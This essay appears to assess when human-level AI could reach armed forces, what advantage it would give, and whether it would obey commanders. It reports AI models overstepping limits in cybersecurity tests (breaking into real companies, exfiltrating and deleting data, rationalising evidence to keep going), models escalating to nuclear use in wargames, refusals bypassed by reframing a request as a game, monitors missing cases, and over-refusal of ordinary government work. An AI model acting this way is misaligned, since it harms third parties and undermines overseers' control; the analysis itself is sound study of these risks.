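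If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The measured figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Such a model is dependable in most situations but repeatedly wrong in a few. This is dangerous for a flotilla whose boats all run the same software, because they could all fail in the same situation.

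Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, partly because 58 percent of the questions included an image. More importantly, extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. More computing power can fix a poor plan, but it helps much less when a system has misread what its camera shows.

The results do not show that people would do better overall. Kelly and colleagues asked four people to answer one question from each group. Individuals got 90.8 percent right, less than the best models scored on a single try. They did not test whether the same people stayed right across repeated tries. They also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks.

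Other tests show the kinds of visual mistake that could lead to a wrongful attack. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. Perception errors caused 53 percent of the failures and abstract reasoning errors only 5 percent. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the picture implied but did not show. In a fifth of the failures, the model had misidentified an object, a person or a person's role. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. A navy that buys a second model from another company to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it hopes.

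In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and three other models had to tell where a person was looking. Each model was asked three times and always answered that the person was looking at the observer, although the eyes were turned to the left. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but a patrol boat would need this skill to judge whether the crew of a drifting fishing boat were watching their nets or the tanker.

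Specialised software can make up for some of these weaknesses. Armed forces already have narrow systems that recognise vehicles and ships, and weapons can use radar and infrared sensors as well as cameras. A human-level model could take a list of identified objects from such software and do the planning itself. This would work well for identifying a missile boat, but less well when a decision depends on a detail that nobody thought to put on the list, such as dry nets.

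AI control of robots' movement has improved faster than many people expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In a video, robots it controls solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 outperformed the other frontier models and most AI systems built specifically for robots.

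This is good evidence that general models don't need a separate breakthrough in robotics. It is much weaker evidence about combat, because a simulated robot doesn't have mud on its camera or an enemy trying to deceive it. Many weapons also have little need for hands. A drone or a boat has to steer, hold its position and aim, which narrow software can already do. For most weapons, perception is therefore a greater obstacle than movement.

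### Testing, approval and production

Once the technology works, an armed force still has to decide to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared them to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Many of the other national security experts Pruet's team interviewed also saw adoption as decisive.

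Producing the weapon adds the delays Fearon described for drone swarms, and troops then have to practise with it. Even the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is only a headquarters, needs about a year to begin operations.

Brundage accepts that slow purchasing, aversion to risk and a preference for human control may hold armed forces back. He expects competition to overcome all three, because caution is a greater disadvantage when a rival is less cautious. War increases that disadvantage. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. An army that is losing ground has reason to accept a weapon that fails often if it is cheap and sometimes works.

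That experience may not carry over fully to human-level AI. An army usually loses only one drone when a cheap drone fails, but if a system commanding two hundred drones fails, it may lose all of them or start a fight that its government did not want. Wartime pressure is therefore likely to speed up the use of AI on board cheap weapons more than its use in directing groups of weapons.

AI could also shorten this last stage. Fearon suggests that the greatest military benefit may go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more productive. A system that can do an engineer's mental work could help design the drone, write its software and plan its tests, but it could not speed up steel deliveries or make officials willing to sign. Fearon thinks such political and organisational problems depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

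### A range for each use

The ranges below combine the forecasts with a few assumptions. AI is taken to reach human level at mental work between the end of 2027 (Brundage's date) and 2035 (the later end of Vaynman and Volpe's estimate). Replacing an advisory model is assumed to take about half a year, as it did in 2026. Testing, approval and first production are assumed to take one to five years. Shrinking the model to fit a small drone is assumed to take a year and a half to six years, and perception to improve enough in that time. The last two ranges are judgements, not measurements.

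| Use | Likely period for first use | Assumption that moves the date most |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | 2028 to 2035 | AI masters the hardest mental tasks about as quickly as it mastered the easier ones |
| Directing | 2029 to 2040 | Commanders accept a system whose behaviour testers can only sample |
| On-board, in a small drone | 2030 to 2046 | Models learn to interpret what they see reliably |

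A patrol boat that can carry the full-sized model could come up to six years before the drone, because the model would not have to be shrunk first. If the forecasting panel's median expert is right, all the later dates are delayed by about 15 years. The panel deserves some weight because it was large and varied, but its milestone covers every non-physical occupation, so a model could plan a convoy as well as a naval staff long before it could outperform the best tax lawyers and novelists.

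Human-level AI may never be common inside small weapons, even when it becomes possible. A munition that only has to find one kind of radar and dive at it doesn't need abilities such as negotiation. One capable system at headquarters could direct hundreds of such weapons for less than putting one in each would cost. Human-level AI would be most useful on board where communications fail and the situation is hard to interpret, as on a patrol boat among fishing vessels when its communications are jammed. Armed forces may also decide not to wait for human-level AI, and instead field a less capable general model that fits on a drone years earlier, with worse judgement than its designers had wanted.

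## How much advantage would it give in conventional war?

Human-level AI would probably give an armed force a large advantage over a poorly equipped enemy and a much smaller one over another modern military. Cyberattack is the most likely exception, because software can be used without waiting for factories or troops. Some analysts expect much larger advantages, including a sudden one large enough to decide a war.

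Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argued in a February 2025 paper that human-level AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives the first country to have it a decisive advantage. It might also shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it. They also warned that it might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons, act on its own outside human control, or set off a race that ends in conflict. Mitre presented the same argument to a U.S. Senate subcommittee a month later, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025).

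The first two problems matter most for conventional war. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which exploits so many weaknesses at once that the enemy cannot strike back through its own networks. He asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people.

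### The case for a decisive advantage

Speed is the most familiar argument for an advantage. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI is cutting some military decisions from days to minutes. Suppose a brigade needs 48 hours to plan an attack and get it approved, then 24 hours to move fuel and troops into place. If AI cut the first stage to a few minutes, the brigade could attack about every 24 hours instead of every 72, or about three times for each attack by a similar enemy without AI.

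The same speed would help with large drone swarms. An AI directing the swarm could write new orders for a thousand drones each time the enemy shot one down, which a human staff cannot do. Drones with human-level AI on board could also keep operating when jamming cuts their links, which would weaken one of the main defences against drones.

Faster research could matter more than either. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 a navy would have a century's worth of advances and might be able to find submarines that their builders expected to stay hidden for decades. No military has experience planning for change that fast.

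*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) examines the slower kind of change in the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and cyber defence.

The Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, measures a force's strength by multiplying the lethality of each unit by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a study that uses this law as the starting point for its analysis of quantity and quality. In the study's example, 300 robotic jets fight 950 cheap drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

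The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as the cheaper kind of robotic fighter, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. In the past, a country that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total than one that relied on quality. Cheap robotic aircraft could let such a country field the larger force and still spend less.

The square law favours numbers because it assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at any enemy. Jets that fired from beyond the drones' range would do much better. The example is also weak evidence about human-level AI in particular, since narrow software can fly a cheap drone. A general system would improve coordination and make deception more convincing.

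According to the study, deception is likely to become much more effective, because AI could direct decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements so that the real force is hard to pick out. ScienceBlog reports that the study gives a mathematical reason why even a superintelligence could not always see through such deception. Combining data from many sensors is an "NP-hard" problem, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But that limit concerns the hardest cases, and an approximate answer may be good enough to aim a missile. A simpler and more convincing argument in the study is that no AI can analyse information its sensors never collected.

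For the same reason, the study doesn't predict that a single, highly capable AI at headquarters will run a whole war. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. Better AI would help both, but armed forces would still have reason to rely on mission command. The study therefore describes large changes in how armed forces fight, but doesn't predict a weapon that wins by itself.

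### Outguessing an opponent

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence or speed would bring easy victories against a capable enemy. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he points out that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If they choose partly at random, even a perfect intelligence will often guess wrong.

A simple game shows why. An attacker can advance along a coast road or a hill road, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The table gives the attacker's chance of breaking through.

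| | Defender guards the coast road | Defender guards the hill road |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on the coast road** | 20% | 80% |
| **Attack on the hill road** | 60% | 20% |

An attack on a guarded road succeeds 20 percent of the time. If the defender always guards the coast road, the attacker will learn to use the hill road and succeed 60 percent of the time. Always guarding the hill road is worse for the defender, because attacks on the coast road then succeed 80 percent of the time. The defender does best by choosing at random, with a 60 percent chance of guarding the coast road. An attack on the coast road then succeeds 44 percent of the time (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80), and so does an attack on the hill road (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20).

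Even an AI that understood the game perfectly could not raise the attacker's chance of success above 44 percent, because the chance is the same on both roads. A defender who chose by tossing a coin would still hold the attacker to 50 percent.

The attacker can do better by changing the game, through better intelligence or better weapons. If its satellites or hackers revealed which road the defender had chosen, it could always take the other one and succeed 68 percent of the time. A defender who realised its choice was visible would always guard the coast road, which would cut the attacker's success rate to 60 percent. If drone swarms instead raised the chance of success against a guarded road from 20 to 50 percent, the attacker would succeed 57.5 percent of the time against the defender's best random mix of the two roads.

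Weisiger is right about pure reasoning, but AI could also improve an attacker's information and weapons. It could exploit patterns that commanders under pressure may fall into without noticing. A defender can avoid such patterns by using dice or a random-number generator to make choices, although few generals would want to justify this to their government.

Real campaigns also involve risks that no one can calculate in advance. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans tricked the Allies into sending forces to the Low Countries while the main attack came through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AI might have recognised the plan as Germany's best gamble, but the plan could still have failed.

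### Prepared defences and factories

Weisiger next argues that intelligence cannot eliminate the difficulty of attacking a prepared defence. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place. Defenders spread out under cover, combine different kinds of weapons, and give up ground to gain time. An AI that could simulate the battle accurately might find the way through with the fewest losses, but the attacker could still lose thousands of lives and vehicles.

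Fearon adds, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that better targeting favours the defender. Attackers have to leave cover, use roads and assemble for an assault, which makes them easier to find and hit, while defenders can stay hidden and wait. Weisiger likewise expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to take when the defenders use advanced AI well.

This argument is strongest when both sides have good targeting. Fearon himself credits drones with helping Azerbaijan, the attacker, win in Nagorno-Karabakh. Defenders also depend on airfields, bridges and ports, which cannot be hidden. Better targeting could therefore make ground harder to take, but also make it easier to destroy what an army needs to hold it. The war would probably be longer and more destructive, so a government that had counted on a quick victory would be unlikely to get one.

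The need to replace losses also limits the advantage. Weisiger points out that in Ukraine both sides countered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the army using it has to keep replacing it.

Suppose that an army directed by AI wins almost every engagement, losing 1,000 drones a week and destroying 3,000 of the enemy's. If its factories build 800 a week and the enemy's build 3,200, its force still shrinks by 200 drones a week while the enemy's grows by 200.

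AI might help in conventional war by making factories and research more productive. Weisiger's argument is weakest here because it assumes that the enemy can develop a countermeasure in time. That has been true in Ukraine, where both sides innovate at similar speeds, but it might not be true if one country did ten years of weapons research in one year. A lead that large could become decisive, although testing and production would still delay the resulting weapons.

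### Winning the war and getting what you wanted

Even a decisive battlefield victory may not achieve its political purpose. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, and that this was not for lack of military power. Skilful AI propaganda might not help much, because no message can reliably persuade people to act against their core interests. It could even backfire if people came to treat every conciliatory message as enemy propaganda.

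Occupying a country depends on persuading its population to accept the occupier's rule, which is a good reason to doubt that human-level AI would make conquest and occupation easy. This matters less when a government has a narrower aim that doesn't require such persuasion, such as taking an uninhabited island or keeping a strait open for a week.

Weisiger also expects nuclear weapons to rule out attacks on the core interests of nuclear-armed states, whatever happens in conventional fighting. Against states without nuclear weapons, an army that has adopted AI well could have an enormous advantage. The Iraq War showed more than twenty years ago how badly an unprepared army fares against an elite one. Against an advanced military that uses only narrow AI, Weisiger expects a real but smaller gain, because militaries would get much of the benefit of machine speed before AI reached human level.

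### Cyberattack

Weisiger concedes that cyberattack is the most plausible area in which AI could greatly outperform people. But no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even though Russia had strong reason to try in Ukraine. Countries have also learned to protect critical systems, for instance by air-gapping them (keeping them physically disconnected from other networks). Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to get around that.

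Past cyber operations may have failed more because skilled people were scarce than because defences were strong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyber operations have stayed limited: attackers could not predict their effects with confidence, secrecy rules got in the way, and there were too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI will mainly remove the shortage of experts, which has been the most important limit.

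The best evidence that this is happening is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed the network's security, and the institute had not planted any way to break in. The AI models had to find a path and exploit it without human help.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had broken through the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

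The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what the public could do with it. This matters less for war, because a government could obtain or build a model without such safeguards.

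The absence of defenders matters much more. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a security team had a 20 percent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, even that run would have about a 31 percent chance of finishing. The attacker could afford to try again, since a hundred runs at the median price would cost $16,800, but each failed attempt might put the defenders on alert.

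The test shows that an AI can do expert work cheaply and repeatedly against a well-built company network, but not that it could disable a military network with isolated sections, unusual equipment and people monitoring it. Breaking in is also only the first step, because an attacker supporting an invasion has to know what will stop working and for how long.

GPT-6 Astra did less well in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the most difficult category, Elite. Its scores in the three lower categories were still at least twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so later models may succeed where it failed.

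A splendid first cyber strike would have to disable many targets at about the same time. If the enemy could retaliate from any of 20 separate networks, and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all 20 would be only about 12 percent. It would be higher if the networks ran the same software, because one weakness might then give access to all of them.

Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in the long run. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 likely effects and concludes that they do not all favor the same side. Burdette's team gives one reason for optimism: AI could find and remove weaknesses before anyone installs the software. An attacker, who now needs only one flaw among millions of lines of code, would then have fewer to find.

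Cyber attackers seem to have the advantage for now. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Two months later the centre described a "marked rise" in attacks that use AI, but found that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers had become faster and more persistent, and mostly caught organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

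A national lead in cyberattack might not last long. In 2025 the best models that anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and the gap later narrowed, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute cautioned that these models might take longer to match the most recent jumps in frontier capability. A government with such a lead would have to use it soon, before it shrank, and would need forces ready to exploit the disruption before the enemy repaired its systems.

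Air gaps will also protect less of a force as armies adopt AI, because a system that directs two hundred drones needs working links to them, while a missile store can stay disconnected. ScienceBlog reports a similar warning from the RAND study that an enemy who took over the AI guarding a network could gain access to all of it. A cyberattack may therefore do the most damage to the army that relies most on AI.

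### Why organisation may matter more than the model

Mitre told the Senate that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Chinese military writers seem to hold a similar view. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they treat integration as the key to their plans for military AI.

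An expert interviewed by Pruet's team at OpenAI said that armed forces have a "visceral belief gap" about AI rather than an "information gap". Officers can read many reports about a model and still not trust it enough to change how they work. The team's paper therefore recommends creating places where commanders can experiment and train with AI safely. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, described leaders as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

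OpenAI sells AI to the Pentagon and benefits if armed forces adopt it faster, so its choice of theme is unsurprising, but a Pentagon official's experience also supports the argument. The official got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. If that was typical, better access and tools could speed up some work twelvefold without any improvement in the underlying models.

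An army also gains little from a better model if it keeps the same procedures around it. Pruet's team compares this to early factories that gained little from electricity at first because they used it as a direct replacement for a central source of mechanical power. In the earlier example, suppose that briefings and approvals take up half of the brigade's 48 hours of planning. If the army keeps them, it can attack only every 48 hours instead of every 24, and its advantage over an enemy without AI falls from three attacks for each enemy attack to three for every two.

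CSIS proposes replacing large headquarters, whose design dates from Napoleon's time, with smaller staffs supported by AI. Burdette's team wants the Pentagon to accept that it will lose many drones and to resist adding expensive features to each one. Such changes threaten careers, budgets and established ways of working, so a rival with a slightly worse model and a more flexible army could gain the advantage.

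Using AI for cyberattacks requires much less reorganisation than using it across an army. A small team with a frontier model and enough computing power could carry them out, so a country whose army adopts AI slowly could still be among the first to use it for a serious cyberattack.

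## Would a human-level system do what its commanders intend?

A human-level system would probably do what its commanders intend most of the time, but nobody can yet show that it would do so reliably enough to command weapons. In tests, frontier models have usually pursued the tasks people set them. In the worst cases, a model pursued its task in ways nobody wanted and explained away the signs that it should stop.

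A narrow autonomous weapon usually fails by hitting the wrong target. A Phalanx gun, for instance, might fire on a friendly helicopter and kill the crew. Investigators would still know what the gun's designers meant it to do, and they could look for the sensor reading or rule that went wrong.

A human-level system could make the same mistake, and it could also fail in ways that a Phalanx can't. If it were ordered to keep a strait open for a week, it might identify every vessel correctly and then sink the whole fishing fleet so that no boat could lay mines. It might mistake a real war for an exercise. It might also refuse an order, or perfectly carry out orders from someone who has no right to give them.

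### Test models that broke into real systems

The best evidence of a model misjudging its situation comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong. Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and later found a fourth. Each test gave a Claude model a fictional scenario, a target computer and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products.

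Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

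Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm.

Two experiments with Mythos 5 support this conclusion. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In the second, the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

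Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Clear orders about what is off limits would therefore help more with a system like Opus 4.7 than with one like Mythos 5.

Armed forces would have particular trouble with this kind of bias. They rehearse on the same screens and networks they would use in a war, and a military model would probably learn mostly from simulated battles. A system biased towards carrying on could dismiss a report of civilians near a target as part of an exercise or as enemy deception. Deception would be harder to rule out, because enemies do use it in war.

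The circumstances were unusual, however, because people had told the models to hack something and none of the instructions specified which systems the exercise covered. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, it found no other cases as severe. It also found no sign that the models had concealed their actions, coordinated with one another or pursued goals of their own. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has given the testing organisation METR wide access for an independent investigation.

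Other cases make it harder to blame one faulty test. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

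Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do the same on a real network. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed the problem because none of its exercises combined signs that the setting was simulated with signs that it was real. Military testers would face the same difficulty in using simulations to predict how a system would behave in real operations.

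### Teams of AI agents

A system that directs two hundred drones might consist of many agents, each doing part of the job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running the same model. In their main experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying under the cost limit.

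In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A navy therefore couldn't predict how a team of agents would behave on a new task from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

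The teams did worse on the sepsis task largely because each agent kept to its own part. They tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task. In a drone force, one agent might choose the targets, another the routes and a third the timing, without any of them checking whether a ferry would be passing when the missiles arrived.

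Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any agent's work. An armed force would find that arrangement familiar. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models on civilian tasks, and in their main experiments they chose goals that no program could meet at the same time. Real orders often contain such conflicts too, as the order about the strait did.

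### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models were prone to sudden escalation, and that Rivera's team found no pattern that would let anyone predict it.

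A later study at King's College London used stronger models and longer games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. Both players announced what they intended to do and then moved at the same time, and they were free to act differently from what they had announced.

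At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won in games without a deadline, but when there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. A commander who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

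The game's design probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory automatically, so a player that held back while its rival escalated lost ground. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, in a setting modelled on the Cold War. Payne replies that every model played both sides, and that the three models behaved too differently for the historical setting to have determined the results. This is a good answer to the objection about the setting, but not to the one about scoring, because all three played under the same rules.

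Models look much more restrained when they answer separate questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and wording and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but making nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time.

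Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Games in the King's College study averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the gap, from 47 to 95 percent, must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the live opponent and the choice of models.

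The inconsistency of the answers may matter more to a commander than the average answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in at least one other. A commander who asked only once would not know that the next answer might differ.

The language in which a question is asked can also have a large effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs regardless of language, so translation is not a general remedy.

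Elbaum and Panter take a more hopeful view of this sensitivity. They reran a version of the 2024 wargame with a small model. When they added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about ways to de-escalate, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model in one scenario, and if a short instruction can make a model less aggressive, careless wording in an intelligence report might make it more aggressive.

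Simulated players also face no real stakes, but neither do people in wargames, so the fairest test compares the two. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether they had to act out a discussion among the players or only state a decision. Those models are now old, and neither the King's College study nor the one by Jensen and colleagues included human players.

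The 2026 incidents make the objection about stakes less reassuring. If a model can mistake a real network for a simulation, it could behave in a war as it does when it believes nothing is at stake.

### What a human supervisor can do

A supervisor has to know when to distrust the machine. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a launch. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) argue in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Petrov could overrule the system because he understood how it worked and how it could fail. An officer who receives a confident estimate from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct has much less basis for judging whether to trust it.

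One famous case can't show how often people trust machines too much, but the danger that they will probably grows as a system improves. If a planning model gives sound advice 99 times in a row, its supervisor has had no practice catching errors and has learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

Speed is a separate problem. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the U.S. Army War College, expect human supervisors to become a bottleneck and then take risky shortcuts. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

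Suppose 200 drones each propose a strike every ten minutes, which makes 20 proposals a minute. An officer who needs 30 seconds to check each one can handle two a minute, so the force needs ten officers. If it has only one, that officer must either spend three seconds on each proposal or let nine out of ten through unchecked.

Narrow software can also work faster than people can supervise it. Nazir and Imtiaz write that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems produced targets in Gaza faster than analysts could independently verify them. With a general system, the supervisor also has to judge the plan behind the targets, which takes longer still.

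Kendall's warning fits some decisions better than others. A ship's crew has no time to debate an incoming missile, but a navy can usually take an hour to decide whether to attack another country's coast. Commanders could let the system act alone within a set area and against set targets, and require it to ask before doing anything larger. These limits would prevent many failures, but the system could still use a harmful method that nobody had thought to forbid.

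A second AI could check the first at machine speed. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's explanation led it to treat the model's surroundings as simulated.

A tired officer reading the same explanation might well be persuaded too. The experiment with fresh copies suggests that it would be better for the checker to see the raw reports before the plan or the arguments for it. That would take longer than approving a recommendation, but far less time than planning the operation again.

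### When refusal helps and when it fails

A weapon with human-level AI might prevent an unlawful attack by refusing to carry it out, as a soldier can refuse an order to fire on prisoners. The Phalanx, an automated naval gun, can't do this. But a patrol boat that refused to fire on a real attacker could lose the tanker it was protecting. An enemy who learned what made the boat hold fire could also trigger the refusal deliberately, for instance by painting a missile boat to look like a hospital ship.

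Today's refusals are too inconsistent to serve either purpose well. Touchent found that several models would not answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A commander who wanted an unlawful plan could disguise the request in the same way. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, GLM-4.7 gave more invalid answers than any other model, yet it refused only five of about 47,600 questions. Models have also sometimes refused ordinary government work to no purpose, as the US health agency found with Claude.

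A system that rightly refuses to act may do so partly by luck. The internal research model in Anthropic's tests stopped its attack once it identified the accounts as real, but when researchers reran the incident from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

How much harm a wrong refusal does depends on how the armed force uses the system. When the system only advises, a staff officer who gets no answer can write the plan without help or ask another model. When it directs forces, a refusal could stop two hundred drones in the middle of an operation, and their commander would need a way to take over at once. When it controls a boat whose radio the enemy has jammed, nobody can hear the objection, so the boat needs a safe default, such as moving away or defending only itself.

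A system also needs a proper way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems. A military system could have a way to halt and report its reasons to a named officer, who could correct a mistake or take the objection seriously. Removing refusals would make the system more convenient to use, but the officer would then get no warning.

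### Obedience to the wrong people

Some rulers may want forces that never refuse orders. Hill and Gerras argue that totalitarian regimes have to fear their own armies, and that autonomous weapons would make them less dependent on soldiers who might turn against them. Such weapons would also tighten central control. Russia and China have a further incentive because their working-age populations are shrinking. This argument about motives is plausible, but Hill and Gerras name no regime that has chosen its weapons for this reason.

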